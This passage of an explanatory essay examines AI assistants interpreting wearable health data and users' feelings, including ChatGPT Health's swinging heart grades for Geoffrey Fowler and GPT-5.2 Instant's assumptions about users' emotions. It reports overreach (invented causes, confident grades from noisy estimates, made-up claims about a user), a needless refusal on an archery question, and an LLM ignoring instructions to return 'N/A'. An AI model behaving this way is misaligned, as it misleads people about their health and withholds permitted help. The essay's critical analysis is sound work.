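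The researchers conclude that participants gave more weight to how their bodies felt than to readings. One woman did not usually see a doctor right away about an abnormal value, but paid more attention if it lasted for days and she had symptoms. However, the researchers also describe a woman who trusted a reading over a symptom. When she was short of breath, she checked her blood oxygen, saw that it was still high, and decided to sit down and relax instead of seeking help. A normal oxygen level does not rule out a heart problem, so this may have been the riskiest case in the study of someone trusting a reading.

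Participants' views on AI were mostly hypothetical. They tried or saw two chatbots, a general health assistant from the World Health Organization and a prototype for heart patients' data, but none had used one in daily life that interpreted their own records. They wanted an adviser whose suggestions they could ignore. One compared it to Jiminy Cricket, who "sits on your shoulder and gives advice". They also wanted experts to oversee the AI, and several disliked frequent prompts. One man wanted a system that would contact his cardiologist when it noticed something and otherwise leave him alone.

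Participants' wishes for explanations and for an AI that knows them well could both encourage overreach. One participant complained that his app "just tells me that there's something wrong with me" without giving a reason. For many abnormal values the record contains no reason, and he will be more satisfied with an unsupported one than with being told that. He also worried that an AI that didn't know him well enough would give inaccurate information. The worry is sensible, but in the audit by Zhu and colleagues, giving models more kinds of data did not reliably stop them from guessing.

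Dai and colleagues propose that a chatbot refer uncertain cases to a clinician and ask questions instead of offering conclusions. In one of their sample replies, the chatbot acknowledges the user's theory without confirming it, noting that the user usually links low activity to poor sleep and asking whether they would like to consider other factors.

### Twenty students and 2,030 summaries

Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (low- and middle-income countries), measured trust before and after people received AI summaries of their data. The team in Lahore, Pakistan, built a screenless wristband from parts costing $12.72 and connected it to a language model that sent messages over WhatsApp. Twenty university students each used it for 96 hours. They received 2,030 scheduled summaries in total, about 100 each, and almost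 as many recommendations.

Among 20 students, average trust in AI rose from 3.25 to 3.80 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their rating of their own understanding of health data rose by the same amount. The study had no control group, so the novelty of the device or a wish to please the researchers could explain part of the rise.

Even if the summaries caused all of the rise in trust, that would not show that students' trust had become better calibrated. Researchers would also need to know which summaries the data supported and whether students believed those more than the rest.

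| | Warranted summaries believed | Unwarranted summaries believed | Total believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60 |
| Later, if the student has become more trusting | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 70 |
| Later, if the student has become more discerning | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 70 |

Both students go from believing 60 summaries to believing 70. The more trusting student believes 70% of both the warranted and the unwarranted summaries, while the more discerning student believes 90% of the warranted ones and 40% of the unwarranted ones. Both would score the same on a survey that measured only how much people trust AI. A student's trust could even fall while becoming better calibrated, if the student kept believing the original 36 warranted summaries but rejected most of the 24 unwarranted ones they had believed before.

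Some of the real summaries may have deserved doubt. Ahsan and colleagues tested their method on 1,003 recordings from a public collection. A conventional algorithm gave a heart rate and oxygen level for 70.29% of the recordings and rejected the rest as too noisy. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave values for all of them, although its instructions were to return "N/A" for invalid data. Its heart-rate estimates were off by an average of 12 beats per minute, compared with 22 for the conventional algorithm. An error of 12 could still turn a resting pulse of 70 into 82, and the average doesn't show how the model did on the roughly 300 recordings the algorithm rejected.

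One student was shocked when the sensors showed a high heart rate, and concluded, "My judgment is quite wrong." But the sensors were off by an average of 12 beats per minute, so the student's judgment may have been right.

The researchers filled the gaps deliberately, arguing that missing values break up the record and undermine trust. The interviews in China suggest that they are right about how users react. But a gap is also one of the few signs of a poor signal that wearers can see, so a system that fills every gap may gain their trust by hiding evidence they need to decide how much to trust it.

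*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, November 2026), a larger study, also did not measure calibration. Sixty adults discussed their stress with a chatbot for four weeks. For half of them, the chatbot could also draw on data from a smart ring. The groups were not randomised. Among those with the ring, 44.4% praised the personalisation, compared with 14.3% of the others, but stress did not fall significantly more in the ring group.

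Two researchers read one randomly chosen conversation from each of 15 people in each group. In the ring group's conversations, they found no statement about the body that the data did not support. Yet the chatbot told one participant that feeling mentally "more fragile" was understandable because their body seemed stressed and had recovered poorly. The ring had measured the recovery, and the participant had criticised themselves for a few unproductive days, but the chatbot had guessed that the two were linked. The participant replied that their energy had gone into travelling with their partner. Participants also reported that the system sometimes misread them. The study did not include a trust scale, so it cannot show whether these misreadings made participants more careful.

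### What happens when an AI states its uncertainty

If people can't judge a reading themselves, the system could show a confidence level with it. Most controlled tests of this idea use tasks with a known right answer.

In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists checked 100 images of filled medicine bottles with the help of an AI that was right 82% of the time. Half saw only the AI's recommendation, while the others also saw a chart of the probabilities behind it. After each bottle, all the pharmacists learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI.

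By the end, the pharmacists who saw the chart trusted the AI more, by about 0.68 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test. The reported p-value of 0.04 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the result is tentative. The chart also made trust rise more when the AI approved a correct drug and fall more when it approved a wrong one, though the second result rests on only two bottles per person. Oddly, trust also fell among those with the chart when the AI rightly rejected a wrong drug. Perhaps the chart showed an uncertain prediction, and this lowered their trust even though the recommendation was correct.

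Other experiments suggest that stating uncertainty may not always work. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that showing an automated system's confidence had no overall effect on trust (p = 0.30). In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with an AI more often without helping them find its errors. Another display, which marked uncertain relations, led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the AI's account of its uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

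A stated confidence level can do harm if it is wrong. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared an AI whose confidence matched its accuracy with one that was overconfident. Only 26% of the people who used the second AI noticed its overconfidence.

| | Well-calibrated AI | Overconfident AI | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of its advice | 57.0% | 69.6% | 0.6 |
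| Misuse (relying on it when they should not have) | 28.2% | 41.3% | 1.0 |

The last column is calculated from the reported means and spreads. Stated trust did not differ significantly between the two, so a survey like the one in Lahore would have missed a large change in behaviour.

Warnings about AI in general can lower excessive trust, but they don't help a wearer decide whether to believe the tracker's figure of 5 hours of sleep and doubt its claim about stress. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* found in an experiment with 500 people that messages about specific risks lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with a generic disclaimer, but left people no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew less about AI lost more trust than others, with no corresponding change in that confidence.

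None of these experiments tested how trust changes when an assistant tells users that some of their data are missing. The interviews suggest that trust would fall, since wearers treated a slow or disconnected device as a bad one. Meng and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing how well the sensor touches the skin, how long the person wore it and when an estimate is weak. Specific wording might help, because "Your watch was loose between 2 and 4 a.m." tells the wearer what to fix, while "insufficient data" sounds like a fault in the device.

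### What happens after a visible error

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, studied how an error affects trust in AI financial advice. In their main experiment, 294 South Korean investors received three rounds of advice about imaginary investments. About a third received good advice throughout. For the rest, the second recommendation lost money, and half of them then read an explanation of what had gone wrong.

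The error sharply reduced trust compared with the group that saw no error (η² = 0.141, which researchers usually consider a large effect). Trust had recovered one round later. The table gives averages on a seven-point scale.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

Han and Ko report that explanations significantly improved the recovery of trust. This is hard to accept because, in the table, the two groups that saw an error began 0.05 points apart and ended 0.02 points apart. Most of the reported difference must therefore come from their round 2 ratings, which, according to the paper's order of events, participants gave before reading any explanation. Another good recommendation, or just more practice with the task, seems to have produced most of the recovery. Trust also rose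 in the group that saw no error.

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), a friendly chatbot told each of 120 people something false about health, for example that someone who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Later, the chatbot itself, a second "expert" chatbot or a webpage corrected the claim. All three methods were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs. Participants rated the first chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it had corrected itself, about 0.6 standard deviations higher than when the expert chatbot (4.79) or the webpage (4.76) had corrected it.

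Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to credibility. But participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness only at the end, so we can't tell whether their trust fell and recovered or never fell. The ratings do suggest that an assistant should withdraw its own claim rather than leave the correction to someone else. If the woman's assistant has attributed her short night to stress and then receives a calendar entry for a 4 a.m. taxi, it could say that its earlier explanation had no good basis. Nobody has tested this kind of correction about a user's own life.

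Trust doesn't always fall steadily as errors accumulate. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that trust declined over one series of cases and stayed fairly stable over another. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review, notes that researchers still know little about how trust recovers over longer use, and adds that people who see many errors may stop noticing them. Recovery is welcome only if the system deserves the trust. If an assistant still invents causes as often as before, a user whose trust recovers is trusting it too much again.

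The nurses' ratings also suggest that detecting an error without help takes knowledge of the subject. They rated incorrect recommendations as less trustworthy before anyone told them which were incorrect, presumably because they knew enough medicine to find some of them implausible. In Han and Ko's experiment, people who knew more about finance reacted somewhat more strongly to the error. The woman with the short night has no comparable expertise in what kept her awake.

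### Overreach that people notice and overreach they can't check

Users can lose trust in an assistant that claims too much only if they notice, so overreach may not correct itself. A wearer can challenge the claim that they ran slowly because of poor fitness if they remember running uphill. They can also challenge a claim about a feeling they are sure they don't have. In *Development and User-Centered Evaluation of Smart Systems for Loneliness Monitoring*, an older woman imagined a device reporting that she was lonely while she was happily talking to someone, and said, "I know I would not trust it." *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found that false alerts from real devices occasionally undermined patients' confidence in the technology and in their care.

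Later events are unlikely to contradict a claim about unnoticed stress or the cause of one bad night's sleep, whereas participants in the financial experiment saw the investment lose money.

The invented example of the woman's 18 short nights shows how noticing affects trust. Her assistant blames stress for all of them. She agrees with 12.6 of these explanations on average and rejects 5.4. Suppose that each explanation she accepts raises her trust by one unit and each one she rejects lowers it by L units:

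change in trust = 12.6 − 5.4L

If a rejected explanation lowers her trust twice as much as an accepted one raises it (L = 2), her trust rises by 1.8 units overall. If it lowers her trust three times as much, her trust falls by 3.6. The gains and losses balance when L is about 2.3. If the explanations also change how she remembers her days, so that she accepts 90% of them, the overall change becomes 16.2 − 1.8L, and her trust falls only if L is above 9. Nothing in her record pointed to stress, so all 18 explanations overreach in every version. The versions differ in how many of these she notices and how much each one bothers her.

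The pharmacists' trust fell more after an error than it rose after a correct recommendation, which suggests that L is greater than 1. The size of L for explanations of personal data is unknown, as is much else in this account.

| Step | Main evidence | Measured with personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| People doubt a reading that contradicts their body | Interviews by Meng and colleagues | Yes, but only as wearers remembered it |
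| A visible error lowers trust, which can recover | The experiment by Han and Ko | No, with imaginary investments |
| People miss overconfidence and rely on it more | *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* | No |
| People accept false readings that they can't check | The experiments with false sleep reports and the random mood meter | Yes, but without measuring trust in later readings |
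| Accepting one unsupported explanation makes the next more believable | None | No, this is an inference |

It is therefore plausible that overreach erodes trust when people detect it. The best evidence on undetected overreach comes from a task unrelated to the participants' own lives, where undetected overconfidence increased reliance and left stated trust about the same. Such overconfidence may well raise trust in a health assistant over months of use, but no experiment has followed people long enough to find out.

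This creates a problem for companies that use ratings and complaints to improve their explanations. Runners will report that a summary ignored a hill, and the company can fix it, but few people will report that a summary wrongly blamed stress for a bad night, because few will know it was wrong. After several rounds of such improvements, the product would make fewer of the mistakes that users can catch, so its ratings would go up, but it would make just as many of the mistakes they can't catch.

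## ChatGPT Health's grades for one man's heart

In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, tried ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had just opened to people on a waitlist. It gave his heart an F. Unlike most people, he could ask a cardiologist whether the AI had read his watch data correctly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* reprints his account.

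### From F to B on the same data

Fowler connected about ten years of Apple Watch data, with 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked a series of questions.

| Request | Data connected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and any red flags | Apple Health | See a doctor about a "notable increase" in resting heart rate; praise for sleep and activity |
| "Simple scores for heart health and longevity" | Apple Health | F |
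| A simple score from A to F for the past decade | Apple Health and medical records | D |
| The same question, again and again | Apple Health and medical records | C, then anything from F to B |

Fowler "freaked out and went for a run", then sent the report to his doctor, who said he did not deserve an F. His risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the AI wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research who generally favours AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless".

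ChatGPT's first answer raised one concern and gave some praise, which is hard to reconcile with the failing grade it then gave on the same data. When Fowler questioned the F, ChatGPT apologised that the grades "felt harsh" and described them as a "blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data", a caveat it should have included with the grade. It also offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records, so the poorly supported grade gave him a reason to share more data.

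The rise to a D doesn't show that the records helped, because Fowler had also changed the wording of his request, and later grades varied by more than this improvement. If F, D, C and B were equally likely each time, the second grade would be better than the first 37.5% of the time, even with no new data.

Across conversations, ChatGPT also lost track of Fowler's age, gender and some recent vital signs, and sometimes left out his blood tests. This could explain some of the swings in his grades, because the same fitness reading can be ordinary for a man of 55 and poor for a man of 25.

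OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wild swings. It suggested that ChatGPT might weigh connected sources slightly differently in each conversation, and said it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. The explanation is plausible, but how much weight to give a blood test relative to a watch reading is a medical question, and the answer shouldn't change from one chat to the next.

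Anthropic's Claude, which could also import Apple Health data, gave Fowler a C. When he asked again, its grades ranged from C to B minus, and Anthropic replied that chatbots' outputs inherently vary. Fowler doesn't report how often he asked either system, and more attempts tend to produce a wider range, so Claude's narrower range may not mean it is more consistent than ChatGPT.

Such variation also occurs in tasks other than grading. Kodathala and colleagues put raw wearable records into the prompt and ran each task five times. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave identical answers in all five runs on only 49% of the tasks.

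### Estimates treated as measurements

ChatGPT based much of its low grade on VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise, although it also had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. Laboratories measure VO2 max with a treadmill and a mask. The Apple Watch estimates it from personal details and from heart rate and movement during outdoor walks, runs and hikes. Heat, caffeine or a heavy bag can distort the estimate.

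*Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the watch with laboratory tests of 35 healthy adults. On average, the watch read 6.25 units too low (a unit is one millilitre of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute). Adding 6.25 to every reading would not help an individual much, because the errors varied too widely from person to person. About 95% of errors should fall between 18.2 units too low and 5.7 too high, so a reading of 35 could mean a true value anywhere from 29 to 53. The watch put 5 of the 35 people in the right fitness band and missed by at least two bands for 18.

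The participants were 23 years old on average and mostly very fit, so these figures may not apply to Fowler. Among the ten less fit participants, the average shortfall was only 2.4 units.

An assistant that wants to use such a reading should correct it for the average error and then move it towards what is typical for people like the user. The noisier the reading, the further it should move:

best estimate = group average + r × (corrected reading − group average)

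r = spread² / (spread² + error²)

Here "spread" is how much people in the group differ and "error" is how much the watch's errors vary, both as standard deviations. Suppose that men of a user's age average 38 with a spread of 8, and his watch reads 28. Taken as a measurement, this puts him in the lowest 11%. Using rounded figures from the study, the corrected reading is 34 and the error is 6:

r = 64 / (64 + 36) = 0.64

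best estimate = 38 + 0.64 × (34 − 38) ≈ 35.4

That is around the 37th percentile, or slightly below average. Using the figures for the less fit participants gives about 32, near the 24th percentile. The assistant could therefore grade the same reading of 28 anywhere from bad to mediocre, depending on which errors it allows for.

ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, the small variations in the time between heartbeats. "You sure don't want to go with that as your main driver," Topol said. *The Validity of Apple Watch Series 9 and Ultra 2* (O'Grady, Lambe and colleagues, 2024) compared 316 watch readings from 39 adults with readings from a chest strap. The watch's variability readings were off by 29% on average, and its resting heart rate readings by 6%.

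An accurate reading could still mislead. Doctors who judge cardiac risk with this measure use 24-hour recordings, where a value under 50 milliseconds can be a bad sign. O'Grady and colleagues point out that short resting readings correlate poorly with 24-hour ones. A model that applied the 24-hour threshold to a few minutes of watch data could rate a healthy person's heart as weak. It is unknown whether ChatGPT did this with Fowler's data.

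Single readings of resting heart rate are fairly good, but Fowler's chart showed big swings whenever he got a new watch, which suggests that the devices measured it differently. His heart may also have changed at those times, but it is unlikely to have done so with each new watch. ChatGPT still treated the data as a clear signal about his health.

Research on another measure supports the general worry, though not the exact explanation. *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement* (Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues, 2025) compared the week before an upgrade with the week after. One new version of the watch's software raised recorded exercise by 13%, and two others lowered it by 8% and 9%. The 8% fall is less convincing, because exercise had risen by 10% the week before, with no upgrade. Changing to a new watch made no difference on average. The study covered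 exercise minutes and calories, not resting heart rate, so it can't show what happened in Fowler's chart.

The system built by Kodathala and colleagues calculates a separate baseline for each device a person uses. When the device changes, it starts a new baseline, which requires at least 14 usable days of data. This would have split Fowler's decade of data into several shorter records, and ChatGPT could have described each one without claiming a ten-year trend.

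### A bounded answer to the same request

A bounded answer need not have been a refusal. The American Heart Association already publishes a score from 0 to 100 for cardiovascular health, based on diet, activity, nicotine, sleep, weight, cholesterol, blood sugar and blood pressure. Neither VO2 max nor heart-rate variability counts towards it. With Fowler's medical records connected, ChatGPT could have written:

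> I can't give your heart a reliable grade for the past decade. Your resting heart rate jumps when you change watches, so I can't tell whether it has really risen. Your VO2 max is an estimate and could be well off. I can work out your current American Heart Association score using your recent blood pressure and blood tests, but first I need to know what you usually eat and whether you smoke or vape.

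This gives Fowler most of what he asked for. The scale is public, so his doctor could check the result, and if ordinary code calculated the score, the same inputs would always produce the same number. The score would still describe his habits and risk factors, not the condition of his arteries.

### Does asking for a grade justify giving one?

One can object that Fowler asked for a simple score, and a simple score leaves out the qualifications. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* quotes a version of his prompt that also requested component scores and an overall evaluation of his longevity, which is a lot to infer from watch data. Both companies said their products do not provide clinical assessments.

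Fowler replied that he hadn't asked whether he had heart disease. He had asked how he was doing, which is an obvious question after uploading ten years of data. If the chatbots couldn't answer it, they could have said so. They had turned down part of a request when they declined to estimate the age at which he would die.

Fowler has the stronger argument, because the problem was the data behind the grade, not its brevity. His doctor also answered briefly, with a "no" and a remark about his low risk, but had grounds for judging that risk. Users can choose the length and form of an answer, but wanting a grade doesn't improve the data it is based on.

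The harder case is a user who knows the data are poor and wants a guess anyway. Refusing would be unhelpful, but a guess from weak evidence should stay close to what is typical, as in the VO2 max calculation. An F is as far from typical as the scale allows. The assistant should also say that it is guessing without being asked. Fowler could have added rules about evidence to his prompt, as the researchers did in the audit of unusual days, but a user who knows which rules to add has little need for the grade.

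The companies' disclaimers don't settle the matter either, because someone who reads that a product is not for diagnosis and then gets an F for his heart will probably remember the grade better than the disclaimer.

### One bad result and one good one

In the same week, Amy Gleason gave a very different account of the product. Gleason, a former nurse, was acting head of the US DOGE Service and an adviser to the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. Her daughter Morgan, 27, has a rare autoimmune disease and had hoped to join a trial that might free her from 21 medicines a day. The organisers turned her down because her records listed ulcerative colitis and they thought it too risky to take her off her medicines.

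According to MedCity News, Morgan uploaded her records and asked ChatGPT Health to find another trial. It pointed her to the same trial, suggesting that she had a milder form of colitis that did not rule her out. It also found a note from an old tonsil biopsy that recommended checking for autoimmune disease. Nobody had noticed the note in the 15 months it took to diagnose her.

The biopsy note is the more impressive result. It was in the record, where anyone could check it, and language models are good at finding one line in a huge file. The colitis suggestion was a new diagnosis. It may have been right, but Gleason's account, as reported, includes no doctor's confirmation and no information about whether the trial's staff reconsidered excluding Morgan. If it was wrong, acting on it could have exposed her to the danger that had kept her out of the trial.

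Similarly, Fowler liked ChatGPT Health for plotting his data and for answering narrow questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. Its answers went wrong when he asked what the data meant for his heart.

Gleason said people should use these tools with a doctor, and that "today is the dumbest these models will ever be". Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, spoke on the same panel and expected the best tools for patients to be more specific to the patient than a general chatbot.

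Fowler's case alone shows that a publicly available product could give the same man an F and a B without any change in his health, so at least one of the grades must have been wrong. It can't show how often this happens, whether other people's grades run too low or too high, or how later versions behave. A columnist is also more likely to write about an F than about a B. No one measured Fowler's VO2 max in a laboratory, so the evidence against the F is two doctors' judgment and the inconsistency of the grades.

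OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, overstates the episode by calling the grades "diagnoses".

Fowler also criticised both chatbots for not suggesting a blood test for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease. His doctor later ordered the test. MedCity News asked whether a man at such low risk needed it, or whether the doctor wanted to reassure him. If it was for reassurance, the F grade had led to a medical procedure.

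### What has changed since January

MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With Apple Health Integration* (2026) reported at the launch that all users would get access "in the coming weeks". The wider release began in late July, only in the United States. By then OpenAI had newer models, which it described as better at explaining uncertainty and asking for missing context. Physicians had also tested the product with connected health data. Users can also review their listed conditions and medicines and add family history.

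ChatGPT can now draw on connected data in any conversation, if the user allows it. OpenAI made this change because more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated section. The change is convenient, but a doubtful reading of someone's heart rate can now also affect advice about a weekend hike. OpenAI may well have fixed the swings in grades, but it hasn't published evidence that it did. Its July announcement doesn't mention grades or give figures on whether repeated questions get the same answer.

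*Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test of the product on wearable data. The researchers gave Fitbit records of sleep and activity to "GPT Health" and to their own small model, and asked each for a summary, an analysis and recommendations. Physicians and medical students then compared 30 answers from each system with the records.

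| Rating out of 5 | GPT Health | The researchers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Data accuracy | 4.08 | 4.98 |
| Use of the data | 4.43 | 4.88 |
| Overall quality | 3.80 | 4.47 |

An accuracy score of 4.08 is respectable for a chatbot but too low for a task that starts with copying numbers correctly. The records were also much easier than Fowler's, because each covered only 14 to 60 days, had no missing days and included basic statistics. The research team supplied the raters and built the winning model, although the raters saw the answers in random order. The raters did not score overreach separately.

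The researchers' system draws on 22 short evidence cards, each listing claims that the model must not make from it. The card on sleep duration, for instance, does not apply to a single short night. This approach would be worth copying. A similar card for VO2 max could include a rule against grading a person's heart on a watch estimate.

*Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT Health answers patients' questions when no personal data are connected, asking 42 questions three times each. Only one of the 126 answers used "I can't" or "I cannot" to describe the model's own limits. This test is narrow because those limits could be stated in other words, and 91% of the answers included a request for more information. Still, the result suggests that Fowler wasn't just unlucky when the chatbot never said "Sorry, I can't do that" to him.

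Broader tests of language models cover only part of what went wrong. On questions that Lee and colleagues wrote about real people's wearable records, models were generally worse at calculating answers from the raw measurements than at interpreting the measurements medically. A model can therefore give someone with ten years of data a sensible medical account of a trend that it has calculated wrongly.

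Tests of how AI models interpret personal health data rarely cover data quality. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, reviewed eight sets of test questions about such data. Of the 27,801 questions they sorted by type, about 0.2% concerned data quality. Most of those asked the model to find missing or incorrect values, without checking whether it accounted for them in its analysis. A model could therefore do very well on these tests and still mistake a shift in readings caused by a new watch for a change in the user's heart.

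ChatGPT Health can also understate risk. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the product's first independent safety evaluation, which used written patient scenarios and no wearable data. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the product recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies. After seeing Fowler's grades, Topol had warned that unstable answers could reassure people who are ill as well as frighten people who are healthy.

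Repeating Fowler's test properly would take a few hundred people with long records and recent medical examinations. Researchers would ask for the same grade ten times per person, then compare the grades with each other and with the doctors' findings. Pu and colleagues say outsiders currently can't run such a test at scale because the interface for sending questions automatically doesn't reproduce the consumer product or its connections to health records. They want regulators to require companies to provide access for such tests.

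## ChatGPT's assumptions about what users feel

ChatGPT has drawn conclusions about users' feelings from a single typed sentence, far less evidence than the ten years of watch data it had when it misjudged Geoffrey Fowler's heart. In early 2026, users complained on Reddit that GPT-5.2 Instant, then the most-used model in ChatGPT, tried to calm them down when they had only asked for information. It told people to take a breath or stop spiralling. They felt "infantilized", according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*.

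OpenAI largely agreed. When it announced a replacement on 3 March, in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it conceded that GPT‑5.2 Instant could come across as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". In one case involving intent, a user asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, and the model began its reply with a long account of what it could not help with, as if the user might be aiming at someone.

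### "You're not broken"

To show the improvement, OpenAI published both models' answers to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". The question shows that the user hasn't found love, has presumably tried, and suspects the city has something to do with it. The word "can't" suggests frustration, but the user could be heartbroken, mildly annoyed or writing an article about dating.

GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." This is probably true, but the user hadn't suggested otherwise. People usually deny something only when someone has said it or might believe it, so if a colleague greeted you with "Nobody thinks you're incompetent", you might worry that somebody does. The model's sentence presupposes that the user fears being defective. The answer later added that none of its possible explanations meant the user was "unlovable".

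An assumption of this kind is easy to miss. The audit of unusual days checked whether explanations inferred a state of mind without direct support, but "you're not broken" doesn't state that the user feels anything, so a checker that goes through an answer claim by claim could well overlook it.

GPT-5.3 Instant still gives this reassurance, although OpenAI praised the model for leaving it out and going straight to the answer. Its answer starts with the point that smart, attractive people struggle with dating in San Francisco too, usually not because anything is wrong with them, and ends by ruling out "a personal failure". Most of the reassurance is now about people in general, which makes it easier to ignore.

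In the new answer, ChatGPT also makes two claims about this particular user. "Based on how you talk about relationships," it writes, the user tends to want authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth. It adds, "You're actually moving to New York soon". Nothing in the question supports either claim, and OpenAI's page doesn't show what they are based on. ChatGPT may have had access to earlier conversations in which the user mentioned the move and talked about past relationships, or it may have made both claims up.

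The user would know at once whether the claim about New York was true. The list of wishes is closer to Forer's character sketch, since almost everyone looking for love wants to be respected.

GPT-5.2 Instant was more careful on this point. It listed four things that are "often" behind the problem, including wanting something deeper than the average dater does, and then asked for the user's age range, the kind of relationship they wanted and what kept going wrong. The improved answer therefore contains fewer assumptions about the user's distress but more about their wishes and plans. OpenAI commented only on the opening.

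A bounded answer could have put the question first:

> People move away from San Francisco a lot, which can make dating there harder, but I can't tell whether that's your problem. Do you have trouble meeting people, or do things tend to end after a few dates?

### How good the evidence is

There is little evidence that the tone led users to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Entrepreneur states that some users cancelled, but Samaa TV's *OpenAI finally fixes ChatGPT's annoying calm down tone* reports only that users on Reddit openly discussed it. No count of cancellations appears to be public, and people who say on Reddit that they are leaving don't always leave. The complaints about tone are better supported, because OpenAI confirmed the fault and had good reason not to exaggerate it.

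In TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'*, a writer gave two models the same five prompts, three of them about small domestic problems.

| Prompt | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Forgot the reusable shopping bags | "You're not a terrible person." | It's "easy to feel a little guilty" |
| Burned the toast | One burnt slice "does not define your life" | It "happens to everyone" |
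| Smelly dishwasher | A paragraph on how common the problem is | The likely causes, with soothing asides |

The newer model was less dramatic but still assumed feelings the writer hadn't mentioned. This was one person's test, with prompts chosen to bring out the fault, so it can't show how often either model did this in ordinary use.

OpenAI didn't publish a rate either. It did report that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.3 Instant made 22.5% fewer such errors with web search and 9.6% fewer without. That measure would miss most unwarranted assumptions about feelings, because few people will report an error when ChatGPT tells them they value depth.

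The complaints and the TechRadar test are about models from the start of the year. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, so ChatGPT may behave differently now.

### What the companies' own rules ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party log, lists an October update with clearer guidance on human intent, memory and personalisation. A rule about unsupported premises normally deals with what the user takes for granted, but in the San Francisco exchange the unsupported premise came from the model.

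Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are more explicit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that Claude should not "make too many of its own assumptions about what the user 'really' wants". Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and should avoid assuming a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information.

The same document asks Claude to pay attention to users' wellbeing. If someone writes that their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, Claude "might notice this stress and consider whether to address it". This fits the warning against assumptions because the user has said that their job is at risk. A mention of burnt toast provides no comparable evidence. Most real messages fall between these two examples, and for those the document relies on Claude's judgment.

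Askell and colleagues also give a reason to avoid blanket rules. They fear that if they trained Claude always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this doesn't help the person, it would learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. Routine reassurance could also come from self-protection. Samaa TV links GPT-5.2's cautious tone to lawsuits against OpenAI, which is plausible, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give this reason.

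Published rules are weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI warned in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge the same about Claude. In an outside risk assessment from March, Common Sense Media (2026) listed among Claude's problems its uncertainty about what role to play on sensitive topics.

### When the user has already described the feeling

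Before chatbots commented on people's feelings, researchers asked social media users about software that would infer emotions from their posts. For *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020), Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 Americans, many of whom found the idea invasive and scary. One compared emotional data to "therapist notes". Participants also worried that such systems would misrepresent who they were. In *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (2022), Grill and Andalibi found that many people saw even accurate inferences about their emotions as uncomfortable and as a threat to their agency. Others doubted that software could detect inner feelings at all.

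The interviews were about largely hypothetical systems run by social media platforms. The ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues saw real inferences and were seldom uncomfortable with accurate ones.

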